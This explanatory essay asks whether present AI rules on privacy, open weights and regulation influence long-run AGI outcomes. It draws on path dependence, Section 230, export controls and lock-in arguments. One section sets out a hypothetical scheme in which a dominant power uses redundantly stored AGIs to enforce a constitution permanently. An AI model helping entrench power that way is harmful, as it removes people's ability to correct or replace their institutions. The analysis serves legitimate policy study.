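# Near-term AI policy and long-run AGI outcomes: whether rules on privacy, openness and regulation shape the path to transformative AI

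## What the question is, and the terms it is argued in

Near-term AI policy means the rules governments are now writing for artificial intelligence. They cover how companies may use personal data to build AI, whether companies may publish their models for anyone to copy, and how much testing, reporting and paperwork governments require. Long-run AGI outcomes are what happens to the world once AI can do most of the intellectual work that people do today. People disagree about whether the rules have much influence on the outcomes, partly because the terms are loosely defined.

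The European Union is considering one such decision. Its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground. The European Commission has proposed a clause that would let companies that develop or operate AI rely on "legitimate interest", a ground that needs no consent from the people whose data they use. Even the clause's immediate effect is uncertain. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* accepts that it might only codify what regulators already accept, but argues that it would settle in advance part of what each company must now prove case by case. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A month later, the talks were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, according to the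 law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

It is easy to imagine ways this clause could affect AGI, and equally easy to imagine it having no effect. If it makes training data cheaper in Europe, a European company might become a leading developer when it otherwise would not have, and the people steering the most capable systems might then be subject to different laws. The clause might also accustom people to having their records feed AI systems, and they might keep accepting this after the clause is gone. Alternatively, the leading models might come from American and Chinese companies with other sources of data, and the EU might amend the clause again in 2029, so that it never influences the people who build AGI.

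Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the first term describes a system's abilities and the second describes its effects, either can exist without the other. Many narrower systems together might transform an economy even if none of them were AGI, and an AGI that its owner kept in a laboratory would not transform society at first.

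A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. To make this measurable, laws usually use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and revenue. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Regulatory burden is the money and staff time spent complying with a rule, plus the delay that compliance causes.

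### Path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of earlier choices to limit or influence later ones, even after the original reasons have gone. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains the idea with its best-known case, the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his machine so that the typebars would jam less often, and Remington finished the layout after taking over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there cannot have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing that had no typebars to jam. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

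David's explanation depends on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's training now had to match the machine's layout. Each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to an employer, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning. Typists who had learned one layout could not easily learn another, but manufacturers could change their keys for little money, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

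This follows the arithmetic of the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats, so each draw makes its colour more likely next time. A first red draw raises the share of red from 50% to about 67%, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, a red draw raises it only to 50.05%. The share settles down in every run, but nobody can predict where, because every final share is equally likely from this start. The expected final share always equals the current share, so adding an extra red ball permanently raises the expected result by about 17 percentage points at the start, but by only 0.05 points at 1,000 balls. Even when the ball is added at the start, red can still end up with a small share.

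David describes a steeper version in which the leading colour's advantage grows without limit. One colour's share then tends to 100% with probability one, which is lock-in in the strict sense. In arguments about AI, the word is used more loosely to mean a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, extended the argument to political institutions. He reserves the term "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes, in which each step makes it harder to switch to an alternative, rather than using it for the vaguer claim that history matters. The economist W. Brian Arthur had traced such increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations, and the Nobel laureate Douglass North found all four in institutions as well as in technologies. They also apply readily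 to laws. An agency, its guidance and the compliance departments that answer to it are expensive to set up, and few people want to pay to replace them. Lawyers and officials learn to work with the rule. Other jurisdictions fit their own arrangements to it, much as new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers preferred another (an example from the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*). Firms invest in the expectation that the rule will stay, which makes it more likely to stay.

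Pierson also points to vested interests. People who gain authority from a rule can use it to change other rules in their own favour, and a small early advantage may widen until opponents stop contesting it. Competition seldom removes a bad law the way it removes a bad product from a market. Politicians have short time horizons, and most political institutions make the status quo easier to defend than to change. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations as evidence that organised interests last. Of the 58 associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-gender groups), 26 still exceeded that threshold in the late 1990s. But the count includes only groups that grew very large, so it is weak evidence about ordinary lobbies and no evidence about rules whose beneficiaries never organise. Pierson also accepts that policies are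 generally easier to change than constitutional arrangements.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that many of the supposed cases of path dependence fail. David had relied on wartime experiments by the US Navy, in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the Navy's evidence was poor and that better tests found no such advantage. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, likewise found that QWERTY and its European variants were efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, reports that critics have also seriously disputed the facts of other examples, including the contests between alternating and direct current and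 between VHS and Betamax. If QWERTY won because it was good, a different start might well have led to the same keyboard. Showing that something has lasted therefore does not prove path dependence unless one also shows that an alternative could have lasted in its place.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued on theoretical grounds, in 1995, that it makes little sense to call an outcome inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. They added that when a better option was visible, investors stood to profit by backing it, so fixable mistakes should be rare. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected this framework as being of limited use to historians and misleading about economic policy. Pierson's answer is more relevant here. He argues that the profit motive does not apply to institutions, because nobody can patent a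 good institution or raise venture capital to capture the long-term gains from building one.

He grants, though, that for policy the right standard probably is whether anyone could have remedied the mistake, since knowing that some paths are bad may not help a policymaker who can't tell beforehand which ones. Unlike a historian, a legislator voting on training data needs that foresight.

### The Collingridge dilemma

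The British scholar David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a real nuisance, but the commission could not foresee what cars would later do to cities.

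The urn suggests that influence is greatest at the beginning, but the dilemma is that knowledge is least then. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI governance, Paz (2025) concludes from path dependence that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, but does not test this. The dilemma gives no reason to think that earlier regulation is better. Collingridge himself recommended choices that are easy to correct once their effects come to light, rather than either hurrying or waiting.

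### "Near-term" and "long-term"

For AI there is a further complication, because the systems that present rules govern are not the ones that worry people most. It is tempting to conclude that privacy or bias is a near-term issue and AGI a long-term one, and that a person interested in either can ignore the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used these two words and found four different contrasts mixed up in them:

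- capabilities: current systems, or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: effects that society feels at once, or effects far in the future;
- certainty: issues that researchers understand fairly well, or speculative ones;
- extremity: effects at any scale, or mainly the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and writers switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Writers then rebut claims their opponents did not make. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of an existential threat from superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

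Separating capabilities from impacts allows for a combination that the usual pairing leaves out, a present-day system with very long-lived effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible, and what may follow in the longer run from the way data-hungry applications are changing privacy norms. They focus most of their research on such cases because others have neglected them. The EU's clause could belong here too. It concerns systems that exist or soon will, and ordinary legal analysis can address its consequences for people's data, but its consequences for a world with AGI are guesswork. Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument is conceptual, however, and they don't establish how often present systems have such long-lived effects.

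### Four conditions

For a present rule to affect the long run in a way that anyone could plan for, four things have to hold.

- The rule, or its effect, lasts until the transition to transformative AI. The two are different. If the EU allowed a kind of training for three years and then forbade it, the models and companies that had grown up in the meantime would still exist.
- It reaches frontier development. A rule can burden thousands of firms that use AI and change nothing at the few that train the most capable models. It can also reach those few from abroad, through a market they do not want to lose.
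- People can foresee the direction of its effect. Paz stresses that firms adapt to regulation, for instance by moving activity across borders or passing risk to their customers, so that harm may turn up somewhere else.
- Later events do not cancel it. Wash-out is the fading of an effect until the outcome is what it would have been anyway. Pierson's example of such a process is the oil market, where a sharp rise in price prompts conservation and new exploration, which bring the price down again.

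Political opposition can hinder a trend, as conservation does in the oil market. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two recent accounts of how humanity might gradually lose control to AI because they include feedback that reinforces a trend but omit feedback that hinders it, such as organised resistance. The same criticism can be made of a prediction that today's rules will have effects for decades.

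All four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%; at 80% each, it would be about 41%. The conditions are not really independent, since a rule that makes frontier developers invest in compliance also gives them a reason to defend it. A low combined probability does not settle the matter, because the stakes may be enormous. Foresight differs from the other conditions because a rule could alter the long run without anyone having predicted how. But if nobody can tell the direction of that influence, it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another, however high the stakes.

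How long a rule must last to meet the first condition depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that one reason researchers may have for working on present-day applications is a belief that advanced AI is very far off or hard to predict. If a law took effect in 2027, the law or its effects would have to last five years if AGI arrived in 2032, and twenty-three years if it arrived in 2050. A rule that would easily meet the condition for 2032 may well fail it for 2050.

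### Four positions

Some argue that early choices set the path because the institutions and habits that form now will become difficult to change before the transition. The philosopher William MacAskill treats this as a case of persistent path dependence. Others think near-term policy makes little lasting difference, because legislatures will rewrite the rules and stronger forces will outweigh them before AGI arrives. A third group holds that early regulation makes the long run worse, because it fixes in law the guesses of people who could not yet know better and burdens compliant developers most. A fourth would have governments build their own capacity (expert staff, information about what frontier developers are doing) and keep rules easy to revise, since nobody can yet write the right ones.

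People who fear early regulation and people who urge it both expect the rules to last and to affect the most advanced AI systems. They disagree about whether the effect will be good or bad. Sceptics disagree with both groups because they doubt that early rules will have a lasting influence.

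## The case that early choices set the path

People who think that early choices set the path argue that today's laws can influence AGI even if they are amended or repealed before it arrives. A repealed law can leave behind a definition that later laws copy, an office of trained staff, or an industry with money at stake. Some who hold this view add that AGI could make permanent whatever arrangements are in place when it arrives, in which case a rule's influence only has to last until then.

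### Reuse of definitions and institutions

People who draft a law usually start from an earlier one. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. California legislators then used the same threshold in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California used 10^26 again in the frontier AI law it passed later that year.

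The 10^26 threshold can stay the same while the level of capability it corresponds to changes. In the month of his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise California on governing AI. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers need less compute than before to reach a given level of performance, and that some of the improvement now comes from compute used while a model is running. A model that falls under the threshold in 2030 might therefore be far more capable than one that exceeded it in 2023. The report advises policymakers to provide ways to replace the metric as well as update its value. The fact that legislators copied the threshold does not prove path dependence, however, since they may have kept 10^26 because nobody had a better figure.

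Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that when something unexpected happens, governments often turn to the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Institutions are also hard to change once created, so their design can help or limit what governments try later. For example, the EU built an alliance to coordinate AI policy among "like-minded" countries that share its commitment to fundamental rights. Limiting membership this way makes agreement easier, but the alliance would be an awkward place to negotiate with China if AGI seemed close. Stix also warns that the members with the most resources are likely to dominate a coordinating body's common position. She wrote before most of today's AI agencies existed and relied on studies of institutions in other fields, so her argument is a forecast about AI rather than a finding.

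### Spread between jurisdictions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A multinational company may find it cheaper to follow the EU's rule everywhere than to run two versions of its product. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law, as Brazil did with much of the GDPR. Bradford argues that companies extend a rule worldwide only if the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is capable and strict, the people the rule protects cannot easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to split into different versions for different countries.

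For AI, the last of these depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to do it twice to satisfy one market, so a rule about how it trains or tests the model could affect users everywhere. But it can easily label or filter outputs in Europe alone. The rules most likely to spread this way are therefore also the most likely to affect frontier development. A company can still avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, if it can afford to lose the customers.

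California has a different kind of influence because many of the leading developers are based there. Bommasani and colleagues hope its policies will become a model elsewhere, and they want jurisdictions to align their standards so that developers don't face different rules in each place. Shared standards would save money but make a shared mistake harder to correct. Once several governments and every large developer had adapted to the same definition, any government that changed it alone would make the rules differ again.

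### Interests that grow up around a rule

A rule can give organisations a reason to defend it. The EU's AI Act relies on bodies that test, certify and inspect AI systems, and Stix expected new ones to appear to meet the demand. Developers buy these services because the law requires them to, so the bodies would lose business if the EU dropped the requirement. A developer that has already paid to comply may also want to keep a rule that its future competitors would have to pay to meet. Pierson described vested interests like these, which can defend a rule long after its original supporters have stopped caring about it.

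The absence of a rule also creates vested interests. In 2024, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists. Most would have had work without any AI safety bill, but they were available to oppose one. Supporters of early action infer that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, and that after a delay they may be richer and have more customers who depend on them.

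### Duties to disclose

Some rules may matter mostly because of what people learn from them. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that closely resembles Collingridge's. Bommasani and colleagues respond by proposing rules that produce evidence. They suggest that developers publish information about their safety practices and tests, that outside evaluators check it, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm after a model's release. If these measures revealed a danger, legislators could then write a stricter rule.

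Their examples are industries that knew more than they admitted. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately for decades while publicly stressing the uncertainty. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for statements that cast doubt on it. The authors say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

The history of tobacco also shows that information may lead to little action. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first federal rule came in 1966 and required only a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and opposed stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weak federal regulation then displaced stricter state measures. This supports the view that early rules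 have lasting effects, but it also suggests that a weak rule may not lead to a strong one.

### The early internet

Bommasani and colleagues' main evidence for path dependence is the history of internet security. Engineers designed the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about insecure systems in the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law, but the weaknesses he exploited remained. By the time the internet became a commercial network with many more interested parties, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

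The paper concludes that policymakers should build safety into early designs and act while a policy window is open. Its estimate of the cost of missing that window is hard to interpret. It puts the damage to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be at least hundreds of billions. It also does not show that a more secure network would have spread as widely or survived competition from a more open rival.

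The internet is also an imperfect comparison, because a technical design persisted there, whereas the question for AI is largely about laws. The paper acknowledges that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, although it loses that control if it publishes the weights. The internet's history is therefore a reason to worry about technical decisions that many other systems will depend on, but it is weaker evidence about a reporting rule that a legislature could amend next year.

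### Simulation games

Whether decision-makers would notice that they were setting a path is a separate question. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build AI on the scale of AGI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out and describes how the world has changed as a result. Most sessions had 8–12 players, and at least 39 included some people with expert knowledge of AI.

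Players setting policy usually did not seem aware that their choices would affect the circumstances in which governments later had to deal with the most advanced systems. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond, and government policy was usually reactive. Players often began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and bias, then moved on to catastrophic risks as the technology advanced.

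However, players sometimes took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals, and the facilitators worry that real governments might become similarly complacent. If early action makes people stop paying attention, it may be less useful than its supporters expect. American elections also tended to disrupt long-term strategy.

The games are weak evidence about how policy works. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted, so it is unsurprising that this usually happened. They also made technology advance faster than they themselves expected. The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Above all, the facilitators did not compare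 teams that thought about path dependence with teams that did not, so nobody can tell whether thinking about it helps teams do better.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is a better test of whether an early law can outlast the conditions it was written for. It concerns an online service's liability for what its users post. In 1991 a federal court refused to hold CompuServe liable for defamatory material that it carried but did not review. But in 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove this incentive. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts, and it protects services that remove material in good faith.

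Congress passed Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, before Google or Facebook existed. The following year the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main restrictions on indecent material, but Section 230 survived. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service kept its protection from liability even after someone had told it that a post was defamatory, and other courts adopted this broad reading. Search engines, review sites and social networks came to rely on the protection as they grew. Congress did not significantly narrow it until 2018, when it made an exception for some claims about sex trafficking. Later that year the United States signed a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that contained a similar provision. Section 230 illustrates three of the mechanisms above: courts extended the rule to new services, an industry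 came to depend on it, and it spread abroad.

In 2000 the EU chose a different, conditional protection, which a hosting service loses if it knows about illegal material and fails to remove it promptly. The EU kept this approach in its Digital Services Act of 2022. Congress also adopted a notice-and-removal system for copyright in 1998, and that has lasted too. Critics of the QWERTY story argued that persistence proves little unless an alternative could have persisted instead. Here an alternative did persist, in Europe and in American copyright law, which makes path dependence a much more plausible explanation.

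But the case does not show that anyone could have planned the outcome. Cox and Wyden were thinking about message boards, not feeds ranked by algorithms, and much of the law's reach came from how judges interpreted it. People still disagree about whether its effects have been good on balance. Its influence on AI may also turn out to be small, because Section 230 may not cover text that a chatbot generates. Cox and Wyden have both said it does not. And people choose Section 230 as an example because it lasted, so it is not evidence of how long a typical rule survives.

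### From long-lasting to permanent

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how an arrangement could become nearly permanent. The essay, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, answers the objection that the effects of our actions disappear over a long enough period. MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed but argues that this does not mean they always will, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and still ends up in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, the next generation had different values, and their institutions drifted away from their goals. Advanced AI could remove each of these limits.

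He borrows his main example from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants to preserve a constitution. It could do so as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for instance by making all military and police robots obey it.
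3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

Human institutions lack the last step. MacAskill compares it to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's systems were trained to do.

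Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" in the looser sense, to mean a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The world can still change after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China became dominant after building superintelligence, its government might later change greatly, but the range of likely futures could still depend on which country had become dominant.

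A group that starts with only temporary control could still make it permanent. It might be secure for 10 years, use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those 20 to gain 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He even thinks it possible that the framers of the US Constitution will have shaped the very long run, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds its liberal ideals into AGI-enforced institutions.

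He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If V is the value of the long-run future and X is everything that happens this century, one way to write his estimate is

E[Var(V | X)] ≈ ⅔ Var(V).

On this reading, someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 would still face about two-thirds of today's variance in the value of the future. Removing the other third corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between their best forecast of that value and the true value. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation from data, and there is no agreed unit for the value of the future.

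It also covers every event of the century, including wars and the outcome of the race to AGI, so it can't be used to judge how much AI rules contribute. On this account, a present rule matters only if it affects who holds power when AGI arrives or what they want to preserve, because a government strong enough to fix any constitution could discard the rules it inherited. The argument is therefore more persuasive for policies that influence which countries or companies lead in AI than for details such as the wording of a transparency report. Still, it makes the first of the four conditions in the previous section easier to satisfy, because a rule that lasted only ten years could have permanent effects if it was in force in the years leading up to AGI.

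### Weak rules as stepping stones

Someone who thinks only a ban on superintelligent AI would prevent a catastrophe may still support much weaker rules. To enforce a ban, a government would need to know who could build advanced AI, and rules already in place for monitoring developers or their hardware would help. A standards body could supply the staff to oversee companies if a later law required this. Published safety tests and protection for whistleblowers would make the public more likely to hear about a frightening incident, which might persuade politicians to do more. Passing a mild law might also widen the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable.

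This last effect is the least certain. It resembles the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for it, with some results in the opposite direction. Those experiments concern individuals, and legislatures may behave differently. Strict regulation has followed weak regulation in some cases but not others, and even where it did, a general change in public attitudes might have caused both.

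A weak law might also produce regulation fatigue, where legislators feel they have already dealt with AI and see no need for another bill. Federal preemption of state tobacco measures had a similar result by legal means. Campaigning for a mild bill also takes time away from campaigning for a stronger one, and that time is limited if superintelligence may arrive within a few years. The loss is small when an organisation merely announces its support for a bill that has no stronger rival, but large if the bill takes up most of its staff for a year.

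The stepping-stone argument is therefore stronger for some rules than for others. A monitoring system or a trained inspectorate would be useful to a later government even if public opinion had changed. If a rule leaves only a precedent, its value depends on a psychological effect that researchers have not reliably found.

### Rules for present harms and for later risks

Rules about today's harms might help with the risks of AGI, even if lawmakers never considered those risks, if they leave behind laws and practices that regulators can build on. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the two aims are mostly complementary. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to deal with a new threat instead of starting again. Screening models for present harms before release would also give regulators a better chance of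 spotting a dangerous one. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can expose toxic outputs and also show how easily someone could manipulate the model or extract dangerous information from it. Concern about AGI can also help efforts to address present harms, since fear of catastrophe may win support for regulation from people who do not usually care about privacy or discrimination.

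AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, reaches a partly similar conclusion from very different premises. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject the assumption that AGI is inevitable and object to making it the centre of policy. They want governments to hold companies accountable for the systems that exist, and they hope this will create institutions that can handle whatever comes later. They also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weaker democracies would be worse at coordinating, and that countries unable to coordinate could not deal with existential threats. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show whether longtermists underrate such risks.

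However, Loi and colleagues think that the two kinds of work support each other only in theory as long as longtermists (people who give great weight to effects on the far future) dominate the discussion. Even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by an enormous number of future people, will outweigh any present injustice. Tokson and colleagues mainly discuss whether the same laws can serve both aims, whereas AlgorithmWatch is concerned with who gets the attention and money. Both could be right, since a testing requirement might help with both kinds of risk even if its supporters compete for the same funding.

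Tokson and colleagues go further and doubt that rules against one kind of AI risk will interfere with rules against another. Competition law is a counterexample. It deals with a present harm, the power of large companies to raise prices or hold back better products. Suppose three frontier developers agreed to stop training larger models for a year while they improved their safety tests. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that pausing before AGI and coordinating with rivals often led to better outcomes. But the agreement would make customers wait longer for better products, so it might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the American law that forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

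AI developers who agreed to pause could not defend themselves against an antitrust claim simply by saying that they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to share safety tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to pause. Congress could also exempt such agreements, or a regulator with the necessary powers could order every developer to pause, so that they need not agree among themselves. But the law would have to change first, and legislators might not have time to change it once the developers wanted to stop.

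## The case that near-term policy makes little lasting difference

Sceptics about near-term AI policy think transformative AI will arrive in much the same way as it would have without today's AI rules. They do not expect these rules to last nearly as long as the Sherman Act, which has bound American companies since 1890. They can still support a rule for what it does now, since a privacy law may protect people this year even if it has no influence on AGI.

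A rule's effect can wash out in three ways:

- Repeal: a government withdraws the rule, or hollows it out by not enforcing it or by replacing it with something weaker.
- Avoidance: developers or other countries find a way around it.
- Obsolescence: the technology changes until the rule no longer covers what its authors were worried about.

### Repeal and avoidance

Policy can be repealed quickly, as when President Trump revoked the Biden order less than fifteen months after it was signed. It can also be hollowed out, which is harder to notice. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, the AI Now Institute warns of a federal law that would require only basic disclosures and stop the states from demanding more, which the Institute considers as harmful as no regulation.

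A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in draft in June 2026 shows how hard this is to judge. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would require frontier developers to hire independent auditors to assess whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. But it would also preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, so states could regulate only deployment. They could not tighten their frontier safety laws during that time, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law.

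Sceptics can draw on older history for examples of people avoiding rules. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes how Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

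American export controls on AI chips face similar pressure. Transformer reports that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro is under indictment on charges of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese universities with military ties have reportedly sought such chips through brokers. It also cites an evaluation that put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier. This does not show that the controls failed, since there might have been no gap without them.

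Developers can also avoid a rule without breaking it. If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can use the model internally before releasing it. The policy commentator Dave Kasten points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Legislators could close this gap, and LawAI, a legal research institute, wants governments to know more about internal use.

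### Obsolescence and the AI 2027 scenario

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when it seemed reasonable to regulate AI by listing its risky uses. Generative AI then became popular so suddenly that negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which they had time to do because the Act was not yet finished.

Near-term policies might not have time to make a lasting difference if AI develops faster. In *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), the Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State University asks whether "responsible innovation" could cope with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI systems increasingly improve themselves, possibly reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of the decade. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten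 set out the responsible innovation approach in 2013. Innovators who follow it try to anticipate consequences, involve the public, question their own assumptions and change course when they learn something new.

All of this takes time and openness, but in the scenario capabilities jump every month, laboratories guard their breakthroughs and governments race for strategic advantage. A public consultation might still be discussing a system that its developer had already replaced. The initiative sees early signs of this in technology companies cutting their ethics teams, and in developers largely ignoring a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 experts called for a pause on large training runs.

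OpenAI's Deep Research tool generated the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's text, which the initiative's director, Andrew Maynard, reviewed and edited. The text relies heavily on second-hand sources, including LinkedIn posts for some statistics, so it is better read as an argument than as evidence. The argument also depends on the *AI 2027* scenario and applies most clearly to voluntary frameworks. A law with penalties can be enforced without a company's agreement, although officials still need to understand what they are regulating. The initiative calls existing frameworks insufficient alone, recommends stronger measures such as international limits on compute, and warns that waiting until the world resembles *AI 2027* may be too late, so it does not share the sceptics' conclusion that near-term policy makes little lasting difference.

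### Compute, capital and rivalry

Sceptics can explain all three kinds of wash-out by arguing that the path of AI depends on how much computing power exists, who can pay for it, and how intensely companies and states compete. Most rules act on deployment, for example by requiring a label on a chatbot or an audit of a hiring tool, and do not change these factors. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give the federal office that evaluates AI models $100 million a year. In the same week, Alphabet was raising $85 billion to build data centres. The comparison gives some idea of how much money is going into AI development, though a regulator's budget is a poor measure of its power.

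Barnett and colleagues take the boldest position, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They think this because each invention becomes possible only after certain others and then offers rewards that somebody will pursue. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

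They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power and that nobody has cloned a human being. But they say that nuclear power had good substitutes, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did.

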